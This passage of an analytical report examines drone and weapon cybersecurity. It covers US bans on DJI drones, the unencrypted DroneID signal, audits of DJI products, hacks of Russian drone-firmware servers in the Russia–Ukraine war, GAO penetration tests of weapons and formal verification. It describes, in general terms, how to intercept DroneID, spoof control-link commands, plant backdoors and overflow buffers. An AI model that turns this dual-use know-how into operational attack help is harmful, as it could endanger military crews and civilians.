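On 2 August 2017, the US Army ordered its units to stop flying DJI drones, uninstall DJI's apps and remove the batteries and storage media. The order, published in sUAS News' *US Army calls for units to discontinue use of DJI equipment* (2017), covered any system with DJI electronics or software, including batteries and motor controllers. It gave "cyber vulnerabilities" as the reason, without describing any. It also called DJI's products the Army's most widely used off-the-shelf drones. Army engineers had cleared them for flight in more than 300 decisions. DJI said the Army had not consulted it.

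The order cited a classified Army report and a Navy memo from May 2017. *Military Concerns over Chinese DJI Drones* (National Security Archive, 2019) made the memo public. In it, Navy officials cited public research suggesting that the link between drone and ground station was vulnerable, and that the system could upload images and flight data without the operator's knowledge. They were also unsure whether electromagnetic interference could cause a loss of control. They noted that nobody had completed a thorough study.

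American forces were flying DJI drones as mock enemies in counter-drone training, so a leak could have shown a foreign government how they practised. DJI later said it had long since addressed the Navy's concerns, according to CyberScoop's *Navy letter shows military worried about unknown vulnerabilities in DJI drones*. The public part of the 2017 case was about leaked data and accidental flaws, though the classified report may have contained more.

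In May 2018 the Pentagon suspended the purchase and use of all commercial off-the-shelf drones, wherever they were made, until it had a plan for the cybersecurity risks. In December 2019 Congress passed a defence act that barred the Pentagon, under Section 848, from buying or operating drones that were made in China or used Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras, ground control systems or operating software. The section did not list motors, motor controllers or batteries.

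The American Security Drone Act of December 2023 extended the restrictions to civilian agencies. They had to immediately stop buying drones from Chinese and certain other foreign companies, and had until 22 December 2025 to stop operating them or paying for them with federal grants. The law has some exceptions, such as for counter-drone research.

Military units still needed small drones, so in August 2020 the Pentagon published the first five models on what became its Blue UAS list of approved drones. The Defense Contract Management Agency now keeps that list and another of approved components and software. Section 848 does not name motors or batteries, so a drone with Chinese ones could pass the list's check for banned parts.

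### How DroneID exposed pilots

DJI's drones are designed to broadcast a signal called DroneID more than once a second. It contains the drone's serial number, position and speed, its take-off point and the pilot's position. In 2017 DJI introduced AeroScope, a receiver that lets police and airports identify nearby drones. DJI advertised a range of up to 50 km for the fixed version. In a war, an enemy can use the positions in the DroneID signal for targeting.

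In March 2022 Ukrainian officials said that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find Ukrainian drone crews. DJI had described the signals that AeroScope receives as encrypted, but admitted in April that they were not. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022) describes a working detector made from software and two HackRF Ones, general-purpose radios that anyone can buy. An army therefore did not need an AeroScope or DJI's help to read the signals, and the vulnerability remained after DJI stopped selling AeroScope in 2023.

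Intercepting DroneID signals counts as watching on the five-step scale, although it can be deadlier than taking over the drone. Nobody has published a reliable count of pilots killed because of DroneID, and one would be hard to make because direction-finding equipment and intercepted video can also reveal a crew's position.

Non-Chinese drones have this exposure too, because American civil aviation rules now require most drones to broadcast similar data, including the position of the control station or the take-off point. A soldier who uses an American civilian drone in combat also has to turn this signal off. Russian developers have modified DJI's firmware for combat, as the next section describes.

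### What testers found in DJI's products

In 2020 the French security company Synacktiv reverse-engineered the Android version of DJI GO 4, an app for flying DJI drones. The app could install updates from DJI's own servers, bypassing the checks in Google's app store. A second company, GRIMM, confirmed the main findings. DJI said the function kept people from flying with hacked copies of the app that lacked its safety limits. Neither Synacktiv nor GRIMM reported any misuse, but the function gave DJI a way to change software on a pilot's phone, which connects to the drone's controller.

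The most detailed public study of the drones themselves is *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023), by Nico Schiller and colleagues at two German research institutions. They tested the Mini 2, Air 2 and Mavic 2, and later reproduced results on the Mavic 3. They analysed the firmware, examined the hardware and used fuzzing, which is sending a device many unusual messages and watching for crashes or strange behaviour. They also decoded DroneID and confirmed that it was unencrypted.

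The team found 16 flaws. Some could only crash part of the system, while others let an attacker run their own code on the drone or its controller. An attacker who had taken over the pilot's phone could trigger 14 of them and crash the drone in flight. The researchers told DJI before they published, and DJI fixed the flaws. The researchers did not show a stranger steering a drone from a distance. Their results are strong evidence of accidental flaws, and they did not present any of them as a deliberate backdoor.

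US government departments have continued to treat DJI drones as a security risk despite favourable results from their own tests. In 2019 the Interior Department tested DJI models with special government firmware and found no data leaks. Within months it grounded most of its fleet of about 800 drones over security concerns. A Pentagon analysis that became public in 2021 found no malicious code in two DJI models made for government use. The Pentagon said the release was unauthorised and that DJI's drones remained a potential threat.

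DJI commissioned the latest audit from OnDefend, an American cybersecurity company, which tested two current models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, between October 2025 and March 2026. According to DJI, the testers examined the two apps used to fly them, recorded network traffic, and tried to intercept connections and gain extra privileges. They also took the hardware apart, scanned for radio signals from 1 MHz to 6 GHz, and tried replaying, jamming and injecting signals.

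They found no clear evidence of backdoors, no data leaving the United States and no workable way to hijack the drones. They reported ten low-risk flaws and thirteen lesser observations, according to Commercial UAV News. Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* lists examples, including outdated encryption settings in an app and login tokens placed in web addresses, where other software might record them.

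sUAS News' *Independent assessment clears DJI drones of critical national security risks* (2026) overstates this result in its headline. OnDefend limited its conclusion to two models and the period of testing. It recommended continued testing of firmware and updates, and further checks that the chips had not been altered. DJI also paid for the work, although that does not make the findings wrong.

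### How well tests can find a backdoor

A backdoor in firmware could be a few lines of code that wait for a secret message. If the message is a 64-bit number, a tester trying a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Testers therefore have to read the code as well as watch the drone's behaviour, but manufacturers often encrypt or disguise their code. A careful designer could also make the backdoor look like an ordinary programming mistake, so that the manufacturer could deny having planted it.

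Backdoors in chips are even harder to find. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a tiny circuit added to a processor at the factory could stay inactive through ordinary tests, then give an attacker privileged access after an unusual sequence of instructions. To find such a circuit, a laboratory may have to remove the chip's layers one by one and compare them with the design. This destroys the chip and provides little evidence about whether other chips are safe.

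Years of outside analysis have found many flaws in DJI's products but no public evidence of a deliberate backdoor that could seize a drone. This makes a crude backdoor in the tested models unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a well-hidden one, which a government might save for a war. Some of the US government's evidence is also classified, and the Pentagon has cited it in opposing DJI's petition to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that approves radio equipment for sale in the United States.

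### The argument that needs no backdoor

American officials argue that a company subject to Chinese law is a risk even if its products are clean today. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require manufacturers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, possibly before a fix exists, so Chinese agencies could learn of an accidental flaw in time to exploit it.

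Software updates strengthen the argument, because a manufacturer that can install new firmware on a drone already has much of the power that a backdoor would give it. If the Chinese government ordered DJI to send out a harmful update, it would have a valid signature, and no earlier audit would have detected it.

DJI replies that it is a private company, does not make military products and lets users control their data. It offers a mode that cuts the app's internet connection, and in 2024 it stopped letting American users upload flight records to its servers. According to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026), the company wrote to five federal agencies in March, June and December 2025 to ask for a government review, but none of them started one.

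DJI's complaint about the missing review is fair, because the public could have learned from a technical examination how serious the present flaws are. But the examination would not have settled the legal argument, which concerns what the company might have to do later. That argument is weaker for a farmer who photographs fields than for an army that might fight China, because the farmer has much less to lose. The army has good reason to avoid equipment that Chinese companies can update, even if the chance of sabotage is small.

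### The December 2025 listing

A defence law passed in December 2024 gave national security agencies a year to clear the products of DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker. If none did, the FCC had to add the products to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on this list cannot get the radio approval they need for sale.

On 22 December 2025 the FCC went much further and listed all new foreign-made drones and their critical components. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) includes flight controllers, radios, cameras, batteries and motors among the components. The listing followed a decision by a group of agencies convened by the White House. They argued that some foreign governments could compel manufacturers to hand over live data, or could have drones "disabled at will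 via software updates". They cited government guidance but no test that had found a backdoor.

The ban also covers drones made by allies, so the law of certain foreign countries cannot by itself explain it. The agencies also argued that American industry could not meet wartime demand while it relied on foreign parts, and that production had to move to the United States.

The exemptions reflect the same aim. Drones on the Blue UAS list are exempt until January 2028, as are products that meet the Buy American standard, which requires domestic parts to make up more than 65% of total cost. Other companies can apply for conditional approval, but they must disclose their suppliers and commit to manufacturing in the United States. That commitment helps with supply but does not change the firmware in the drones they already sell. Simple toy drones without cameras or satellite navigation are also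 exempt. DJI and Autel equipment remains listed under the 2024 law, and an FCC (2026) notice specified that the Blue UAS and Buy American exemptions did not apply to it.

Owners may keep flying drones they have already bought, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, approved drones can also receive software updates until at least January 2029. Known flaws would stay unpatched without these updates, so the government allows them even though its security agencies described them as a danger.

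On 17 July 2026 the FCC proposed a further restriction that would end imports and marketing of already approved equipment from nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Moon (2026), in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, reported that the agency suspected several companies of selling DJI's products as their own. Four days later the FCC proposed a similar ban on foreign drones with military uses, such as those that fly in swarms or carry thermal cameras.

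### DJI in court

DJI is fighting two designations. One is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has included DJI since October 2022. Listed companies cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. In 2027, a wider ban will also stop the Pentagon from buying their products through third parties, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

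On 14 August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments against its January 2025 listing. It accepted the Pentagon's finding that DJI received Chinese state support, which was based on a news article about DJI's recognition as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to the article, such centres received subsidies and tax benefits. Garcia noted that the legal threshold for evidence "is not high", and that courts defer to an agency's reasonable inferences.

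DJI won on the remaining point. The Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out its entire explanation. The appeals court sent the issue back to the lower court, which may now examine the classified version (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). DJI stayed on the list. The Pentagon had issued a new version in June with additional reasons, including an alleged affiliation with China's paramilitary police.

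This case is about DJI's ties to the Chinese state, and neither the company's partial victory nor its defeats settle whether its drones are safe to fly.

DJI also challenged the FCC listing in another appeals court in February 2026. It argued that the agency had exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and denied the company due process, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026). The case may be premature because an FCC bureau made the decision, and companies normally have to ask the full commission to review such a decision before going to court, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*.

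### Chinese parts in American drones

American drone makers also depend on China. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American manufacturer, which cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring.

Motors are a similar problem because they need strong magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of the materials in them, so an American factory that winds its own motors can still run out of magnets.

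The FCC's list of conditional approvals gives some idea of how common foreign production and parts are. By 21 July 2026 it had 15 entries for drones and components, including products from American companies such as SiFly Aviation and Flock Safety. These companies had sought exemptions from a ban on foreign-made equipment, which suggests that their drones did not yet meet the Buy American standard. The list does not show which parts were foreign or where they came from.

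On the same day, the FCC (2026) began proceedings to revoke two approvals it had granted to Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming to produce its drone in the United States. The FCC called this its first revocation case against a drone company for evading the rules.

Even an accurate Buy American label is a poor guide to security, because the standard measures cost. If a drone's parts cost $10,000 and its foreign flight controller costs $150, the controller accounts for 1.5% of the total. The drone could easily pass the 65% test, even though the controller is the part best placed to steer it. Section 848 would still exclude a Chinese flight controller from Pentagon purchases.

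A circuit board and its chips may also come from different countries. Many flight controllers assembled in China use processors from STMicroelectronics, a European company, while a board assembled in America may contain Chinese chips. In March 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy delivered 1,000 attack drones that it said were built entirely from Ukrainian components. Assembling flight controllers locally lets a manufacturer choose the firmware and inspect the board, but it does not reveal what is inside an imported processor.

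American drones that run PX4 or ArduPilot also have the software flaws that researchers have found in these autopilots, no matter where the drones' motors are made.

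## Drone firmware attacks in the Russia–Ukraine war

DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through third parties. Neither could ask the manufacturer for a military version, so programmers on both sides modified the software themselves. Hackers then began attacking drone manufacturers and the servers that supplied the modified software. These attacks have interrupted deliveries and exposed data, but there is no credible public account of an attacker taking over armed drones in large numbers.

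### Why both armies changed the software

The DJI Mavic is a small folding quadcopter designed for civilians. Its software enforces no-fly zones, limits height and distance, and broadcasts the pilot's position in the DroneID signal. Near a front line, these features can stop a mission or get the crew killed. In early May 2022, programmers released free software that hid pilots from DJI's AeroScope receivers, according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). Ukrainian crews relied on it, and DJI tried to block it.

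The best-known Russian modified drone firmware is "1001", by a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. The group opened a Telegram channel in July 2023 and released firmware for the Mavic 3 a few weeks later. According to Oleg Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware turns off DroneID, removes the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and lets the drone fly without GPS. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that it lets the drone use high-capacity batteries.

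Flying without GPS protects a drone from false navigation signals, but it then cannot use satellite navigation to fly home if its link fails.

Once someone has installed "1001" on a drone, nobody can remove it. The group has had to keep updating the firmware because DJI releases new models and new official software, and by mid-2025 it had reached version 53.

### Servers, laptops and service centres

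Soldiers have to take a drone to a service centre to get "1001", because the group does not let them download it. A technician there installs the firmware from a laptop. The group supplies these laptops, which it calls terminals, and sends them new versions from its servers. By August 2024 the group said it had more than 400 centres, most in the war zone.

Shakirov thinks the group chose this system to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, although there are occasional reports of leaked copies. The system gave a few volunteers a role that a defence contractor would normally have. Russian forces depend on such outsiders for other equipment too. *‘DIY Warfare’* (Omelicheva, 2026) gives the example of Orbita, a communications and targeting system that was not designed by a state contractor and that Russian forces used in a drone strike on Chasiv Yar in 2025.

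By removing DJI's restrictions, the group freed the drones from one supplier's control, but every service centre now depended on the group's own servers.

### The July 2025 breach

In early July 2025 the group announced that attackers had entered these servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut down the servers. It told the service centres to disconnect their terminals until further notice, which stopped installations. The published accounts do not suggest that drones already running "1001" stopped working.

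The greater danger was that the attackers might have put a backdoor in the firmware. The group first called this risk "extremely low", and later said it had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. Both assurances come from the group itself, which needed soldiers to keep trusting its product. A one-week check would also miss changes made by an intruder who had gained access earlier.

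The attackers' behaviour gives some support to the group's account. If they had planned to spread a backdoor through the network, they would have wanted to stay unnoticed until many drones had it, but they revealed the break-in by displaying a message on hundreds of screens. They may have been unable to alter the firmware, or may have preferred an immediate stoppage. If they had altered it, the damage would have been hard to undo, since nobody can return a "1001" drone to DJI's original software.

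Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote. He thought Ukrainian military intelligence was a reasonable guess because the target was so specialised and the agency had claimed similar attacks before.

### How many drones the breach delayed

The only figures for "1001" installations come from the developers and the centres that install it.

| Date | Claimed total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
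| Early August 2024 | More than 90,000 | About 250 since July 2023 |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | About 500 since 16 August |
| Late May 2025 | 250,000 | About 560 since 2 March |

According to DroneXL (2024), Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, doubted the first of these totals, which cannot be checked independently. The gap between the first two totals also seems large. If the first was current when DroneXL reported it on 7 August, the group could have modified as many as 10,000 drones in nine days, about twice the later rate. The discrepancy disappears if "more than 90,000" meant nearly 100,000.

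Shakirov accepts that outsiders cannot verify the totals but does not find them far-fetched, because 500 a day is only one or two drones per service centre. His arithmetic shows only that the network could have handled this many. The totals are also a poor guide to how many modified drones Russia has at any time, because armies lose small drones quickly.

From these figures, Shakirov estimated that the breach could delay 500 to 560 installations for each day the terminals stayed off, so a ten-day stoppage would delay 5,000 to 5,600. This is probably an upper limit, because Russian units had other ways to modify their drones and a centre that normally handles one or two drones a day could clear a backlog quickly. The Record later described the disruption as brief, and no public evidence shows that it left Russian units at the front short of drones.

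### The February 2024 attack

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine had claimed a more dramatic result against another Russian project 17 months earlier. Its *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) announced on 8 February that the agency had knocked out servers supporting software that Russians used to modify DJI drones. The software also let crews send video to a command post and fly a drone from a computer.

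According to the agency, the servers ran a "friend-or-foe" system, and when they failed, the software treated every user as foreign and refused access. This sounds more like a licence check than a system for recognising aircraft. The agency concluded that controlling the drones from their remotes was "probably impossible" and that Russian crews were switching to manual control, but it did not explain what manual control meant if the remotes no longer worked. Kyiv Post reported that the Russian military had lost access to its drones, but later in the same article said only that control was "likely" impossible.

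Shakirov describes a smaller effect. He identifies the target as COS Project, a volunteer effort to develop firmware for drone controllers and monitors, and says its users could not update their controllers. The attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic, which blocks legitimate users without giving the attacker access to the software. He says it is unclear whether they also used other methods. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group, also claimed credit.

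Both accounts agree that the servers failed, but they differ on whether drone controllers needed the servers to fly or only to receive updates. Ukraine's version could be right if the software checked its licence before every flight, but that would be a strange design for crews who often have no internet connection. Shakirov's version is therefore more likely, although a few functions, such as flying from a computer, may have needed a log-in. Even in Ukraine's version, Russian crews lost the use of their drones, but Ukraine did not take control of them.

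### The attack on Gaskar

Later in July 2025, Ukrainian hackers attacked Gaskar Group, a Russian company that designs and builds drones. Two volunteer groups, BO Team and the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, claimed the attack, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency confirmed its involvement. The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025) gives both sides' accounts.

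The attackers said they had destroyed terabytes of technical data and passed design documents, source code and employee records to Ukraine's armed forces. The intelligence agency said the attack had paralysed accounting, production software and internet systems. The attackers also claimed that staff had to set off the fire alarm to unlock the doors. The Cyber Alliance predicted that thousands of drones would not reach the front any time soon. Gaskar acknowledged only "an attempted attack" and said its facilities had not stopped working.

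The Cyber Alliance published samples of the data, including what it said were scans of employees' passports. If they are genuine, the attack at least partly succeeded. But the scans are not evidence that production stopped, since a factory can keep assembling drones for a while with its office network down. Delivery figures from before and after the attack could settle the question, but neither side has published any. The Record could not verify the claims.

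The amount of stolen data is uncertain too. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer* says the hackers gained access to more than 47 terabytes, but they may not have copied all of it. At one gigabit per second, copying 47 terabytes would take more than four days. Even a small part could be valuable, since source code can help Ukraine find flaws in the drones or better ways to jam them.

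### False commands to small attack drones

Most small attack drones on both sides run Betaflight and ExpressLRS, free hobby-flying programs that anyone may change, rather than DJI's software or "1001". *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, an article by a Swedish master sergeant published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes how Russian programmers changed these programs in response to a Ukrainian attack on the control link.

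Ukrainian operators crash a drone by imitating its pilot's signal and commanding it to stop its motors or turn upside down. A few accepted messages are enough to stop the motors, but flying the drone to a new target would require seeing where it was going and continually overriding the pilot, who sends commands many times a second.

In 2024 a Russian group that began by collecting donations for troops released TLRS, a modified version of ExpressLRS. It offered more frequencies and changed how the signal hops between them, to make commands harder to fake. Its programmers also stopped the drone from switching off its motors in the air and made it wait longer before switching them off after losing its link. The change also blocked the real pilot's command to switch off the motors, and some people were injured as a result.

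The same group's version of Betaflight, released in December 2025, reportedly warns the pilot when a drone receives an order to switch off, so the crew knows that a Ukrainian electronic warfare team is nearby. In March 2026 a Russian technician said in *All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*, an article by the state news agency TASS, that every Russian FPV drone now ran domestic firmware and that his own team used protection against takeover. He is unlikely to know what every unit flies, and the Swedish article describes the leading Russian versions as modified foreign software.

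The article counts at least 25 Russian versions, about four of which received regular updates in 2025. Units probably still get TLRS through Telegram, although its developers say they have stopped work on it. This arrangement is harder to shut down than the "1001" servers, and a malicious update to one version would not affect drones running the others. But the arrangement also makes it easier for Ukrainians to get a copy or circulate a tampered one.

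### Malware in captured drones

Armies on both sides repair and reuse captured drones. In 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its drones to punish Russians who reused them. The reports trace back to Russian complaints on social media.

dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* quotes a Telegram post by a Russian project that trains drone operators. The post said that crews had found "several" infected drones at the front. A user on X who follows Russian channels spread the same complaint. A video that appeared to come from Russian sources also circulated, and someone posted it on Reddit with a list of the malware's supposed effects. Forbes then published an analysis by its correspondent Vikram Mittal, and Euromaidan Press, in its summary of his article, gives the Reddit post as the source of that list.

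Other outlets repeated the story. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* mentioned the video's apparent Russian origin but still presented the malware as real. DRONELIFE stated as fact that Ukraine had a "layered approach" with three types of malware. These articles add no code sample or laboratory examination, so they do not independently confirm the story.

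| Claimed effect | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Burns out the USB port of the computer that technicians connect to the drone | Probably an added circuit that delivers a damaging voltage, since software alone can rarely do this |
| Stops technicians from installing new firmware | A locked processor, which many manufacturers offer as a standard feature |
| Lets Ukraine take control when Russians fly the drone | Hidden code that survives the new firmware, and a radio on the drone that Ukraine can reach |
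| Reveals the location of the operator or workshop | A way for the drone to find its position and a transmitter to report it |

No independent evidence confirms any of these effects in a captured Ukrainian drone. The second effect is the most plausible because it requires no malware, only a lock that the builder sets before the drone leaves the workshop. The third is the most doubtful. Russian technicians normally replace the firmware and often the radio settings, so the hidden code would have to be somewhere they do not overwrite, such as a separate chip. Ukraine would also need a transmitter within range at the right time.

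The fourth effect may be wrongly attributed to malware. According to the Telegram post, Ukrainians also put explosives and surveillance devices in drones, and a hidden tracker could reveal a workshop's location on its own.

Nick Aleks's 2026 work on ground control software supports the general idea by showing that an infected drone can attack the computer that communicates with it. The Russian post, however, calls some of the drones "worm-infected", and a worm spreads from one computer to the next. According to Zerkalo's summary of the Forbes article (2025), the damage mainly affects the drone itself or the computer connected to it.

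Ukraine could benefit from the story even if it is false. If Russian technicians believe it, they have to treat every captured drone as a threat, which takes time and may lead some to throw drones away. Nobody has published figures on how many drones Russian units stopped reusing.

### Later intrusions, to December 2026

In a later case, hackers spied on Russian drone operations but said they could not control the drones. InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer intelligence group, reported in February 2026 that a hacker group called Fenix had broken into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus’s cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026) reports that the hackers watched routes, flight missions and chats in the systems used by attack-drone operators for about six months. They passed the information to Ukraine's armed forces, which used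 it to intercept drones and, InformNapalm says, to strike command posts and launch sites.

InformNapalm published screenshots, including one of a drone's camera feed. It also noted that drones found in Poland and Latvia had serial numbers from a series that appeared in the operators' chats. The serial numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the drones entered Poland in September 2025, five months before the report. Still, the hackers' admission that they could not control the drones makes their account more believable, since they had good reason to boast.

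In 2026 hackers also broke into Groza, an app that Russian forces use to pass targets from reconnaissance drones to artillery. Militarnyi's *Hackers Breach Russian Glaz/Groza Combat Control System* reported that they replaced parts of its maps with Ukrainian flags, and that users complained they could not remove the images or connect. Moving a few positions by several hundred metres would have been much harder to notice than the flags and could have sent shells to the wrong place, but there is no report that the hackers did this.

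In June 2026 a group called Black Spark said it had stolen data from servers at Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone that produces a version of the Shahed, according to DSnews (2026). Radio Svoboda reported that a notice of a hack had appeared on the zone's website. The notice is weak evidence of the theft, because defacing a public website is far easier than entering a production network.

Suppliers to Ukraine have also been targets. After the breach at Quantum Systems, a hacker called PalachPro told the Russian newspaper AiF (2026) that unknown hackers had disabled drones meant for Ukraine, which contradicts the company's account. In November 2026 Russia's security service, the FSB, said it had stopped a delivery of drone goggles packed with explosives, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Intelligence Agencies Wanted to Blow Up Russian Pilots* (2026). If the claim is true, the delivery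 was supply-chain sabotage that did not involve firmware.

### Why access has not led to control

The "1001" breach probably brought attackers closer to controlling many drones than any other case, because their messages reached the laptops that install the firmware. The attackers would still have needed to write malicious firmware that flew the drones normally, get it installed and keep it secret for weeks. Even then, redirecting the drones in flight would have required a radio link, which a server in another city does not provide.

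The best-supported cases are the Fenix operation, which counts as "watching" on the five-step scale, and the two attacks on firmware servers, which count as "disrupting". Attackers probably stole data from Gaskar, but the effect on its production is unproven, as is the claim that malware kept Russians from reusing captured drones. Ukrainian operators bring down drones with false commands, one at a time and within radio range.

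A mass takeover would be hard to hide. Crews would see their drones turn away or attack their own side and would complain on Telegram, as they did about the Groza maps. Ukraine's agencies also publicise much smaller successes. The lack of such reports is therefore good evidence that no mass takeover has happened yet, though it does not rule out a hidden backdoor.

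## What security tests of weapons have found

Public reports give a distorted picture of how easily attackers can break into weapons. Intruders who succeed usually want to keep their access secret, and armed forces often classify what they discover. Other groups exaggerate or invent their successes.

Authorized tests provide a second kind of evidence. An armed force lets testers attack its equipment, as the US Air Force did with the F-15 component, and records what access the testers had and what they achieved.

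Testers often start with documents or accounts that an outsider would have to steal, which can make a weapon look easier to attack than it is. Tests can also make a weapon look safer than it is, because testers must avoid damaging the equipment and have only days or weeks, while an enemy may have years. The public normally sees only a summary that does not name the weapon.

### The 2018 review

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the broadest public account of security tests of weapons. The auditors read reports on selected American weapons in development that test teams had attacked between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. The teams tried to break in and checked whether operators noticed them, responded and recovered. Some weapons had to withstand remote attackers, insiders with an account, and "near-siders", people without an account who can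 physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship.

Two testers got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system. A third displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

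Most of this required only basic tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and others used the internet to look up factory passwords that nobody had changed. Another system gave users different levels of access but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. In some cases a simple scan, which most attackers would start with, shut down parts of the system.

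Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

Some programmes did better, including one whose system kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or near-siders (people with physical access but no login credentials). Others had left known flaws in place. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system again. Officials blamed a contractor's error for the lack of fixes.

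Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They pointed to lists of the protections they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that this help made up for limits on testers' time and money that an enemy does not face.

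The testers' case is stronger, because the limits on their tests probably left some flaws unfound. One team had only 41 hours with a system, and another could not attack the contractor's company network, although the weapon depended on it. Most tests imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and did not cover counterfeit parts. Attackers who use capable AI could search for flaws much more thoroughly than these teams did.

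The results do not show how often weapons fail, because GAO chose its examples to illustrate problems and programmes could repair the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO also withheld the weapons' names, so outsiders cannot tell how many were drones. Depending on the system, someone who controlled an operator's terminal might be able to mislead a crew or steer a vehicle, but the public report does not describe a tester releasing a weapon.

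### What had changed by 2026

The Pentagon's rules on weapons cybersecurity have improved more clearly than its practice. It issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides from 2014 to 2018, and its general cybersecurity rules now explicitly cover weapons. In June 2025 it published a new guide to cybersecurity testing during development, and in February 2026 it published a matching manual.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest programmes. The number of major programmes that carried out cybersecurity assessments before key decisions fell from the year before. Among programmes on a faster track, meant to take no more than five years, 4 of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments in time, compared with 3 of 12 in the 2025 report. The share fell from 25% to 21%, but one more programme doing so would have turned the drop into a rise, so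 the figures are better evidence that the rate remains low than that it is falling.

Flaws found before production are cheaper to fix. But the Air Force plans to run two important cybersecurity tests of the B-52 bomber's new radar only after production starts. If the tests reveal a serious flaw, the Air Force may have to change radars it has already built.

More programmes than before reported following "zero trust" principles, under which a system checks every request for access, even from inside its own network. This addresses a problem seen in the earlier tests, where teams that got in could often move around freely. But most programmes still have no zero-trust strategy. Some said they did not need one because their system had no network connection, which is a weak reason because malware can travel on portable drives.

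GAO judged the programmes by 2020 guidance because it did most of its work before the new rules came out. It counted assessments, not successful break-ins, so its figures do not show whether two testers would now need longer than a day to take control of a weapon.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office, which oversees security tests of weapons, to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number.

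### How a proof differs from a test

A test can reveal a flaw but cannot rule out others. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software has a stated property, such as never writing outside the memory set aside for it.

Suppose a drone's software reserves 64 bytes of memory for an incoming message, but lets the sender state a length of up to 255 bytes. If the software copies a 200-byte message into this space, the last 136 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to run their own program on the drone.

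Testers can try millions of messages, but there are 2⁵¹² possible messages of 64 bytes alone. A proof needs only two cases. If the stated length is more than 64, the software discards the message and copies nothing. Otherwise it copies at most 64 bytes, which fit. The property therefore holds for every message. In general, a proof establishes that

for every input x: if A(x), then P(f(x))

where f is the program, A is what the proof assumes about the input and the machine, and P is the property. If an assumption in A is false, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the real system.

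Real programs need far longer proofs, so a separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives figures for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. Its designers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. Writing the microkernel took two person-years. The 20 person-years usually cited for verifying it consist of 11 for the proof and nine for improving the proof tools.

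### The HACMS quadcopter and helicopter

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to build vehicles without the software flaws that hackers commonly exploit. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry up to two pilots.

The quadcopter originally ran ArduPilot's software for multicopters, with no security. Professional testers connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves, which counts as "steering" on the five-step scale.

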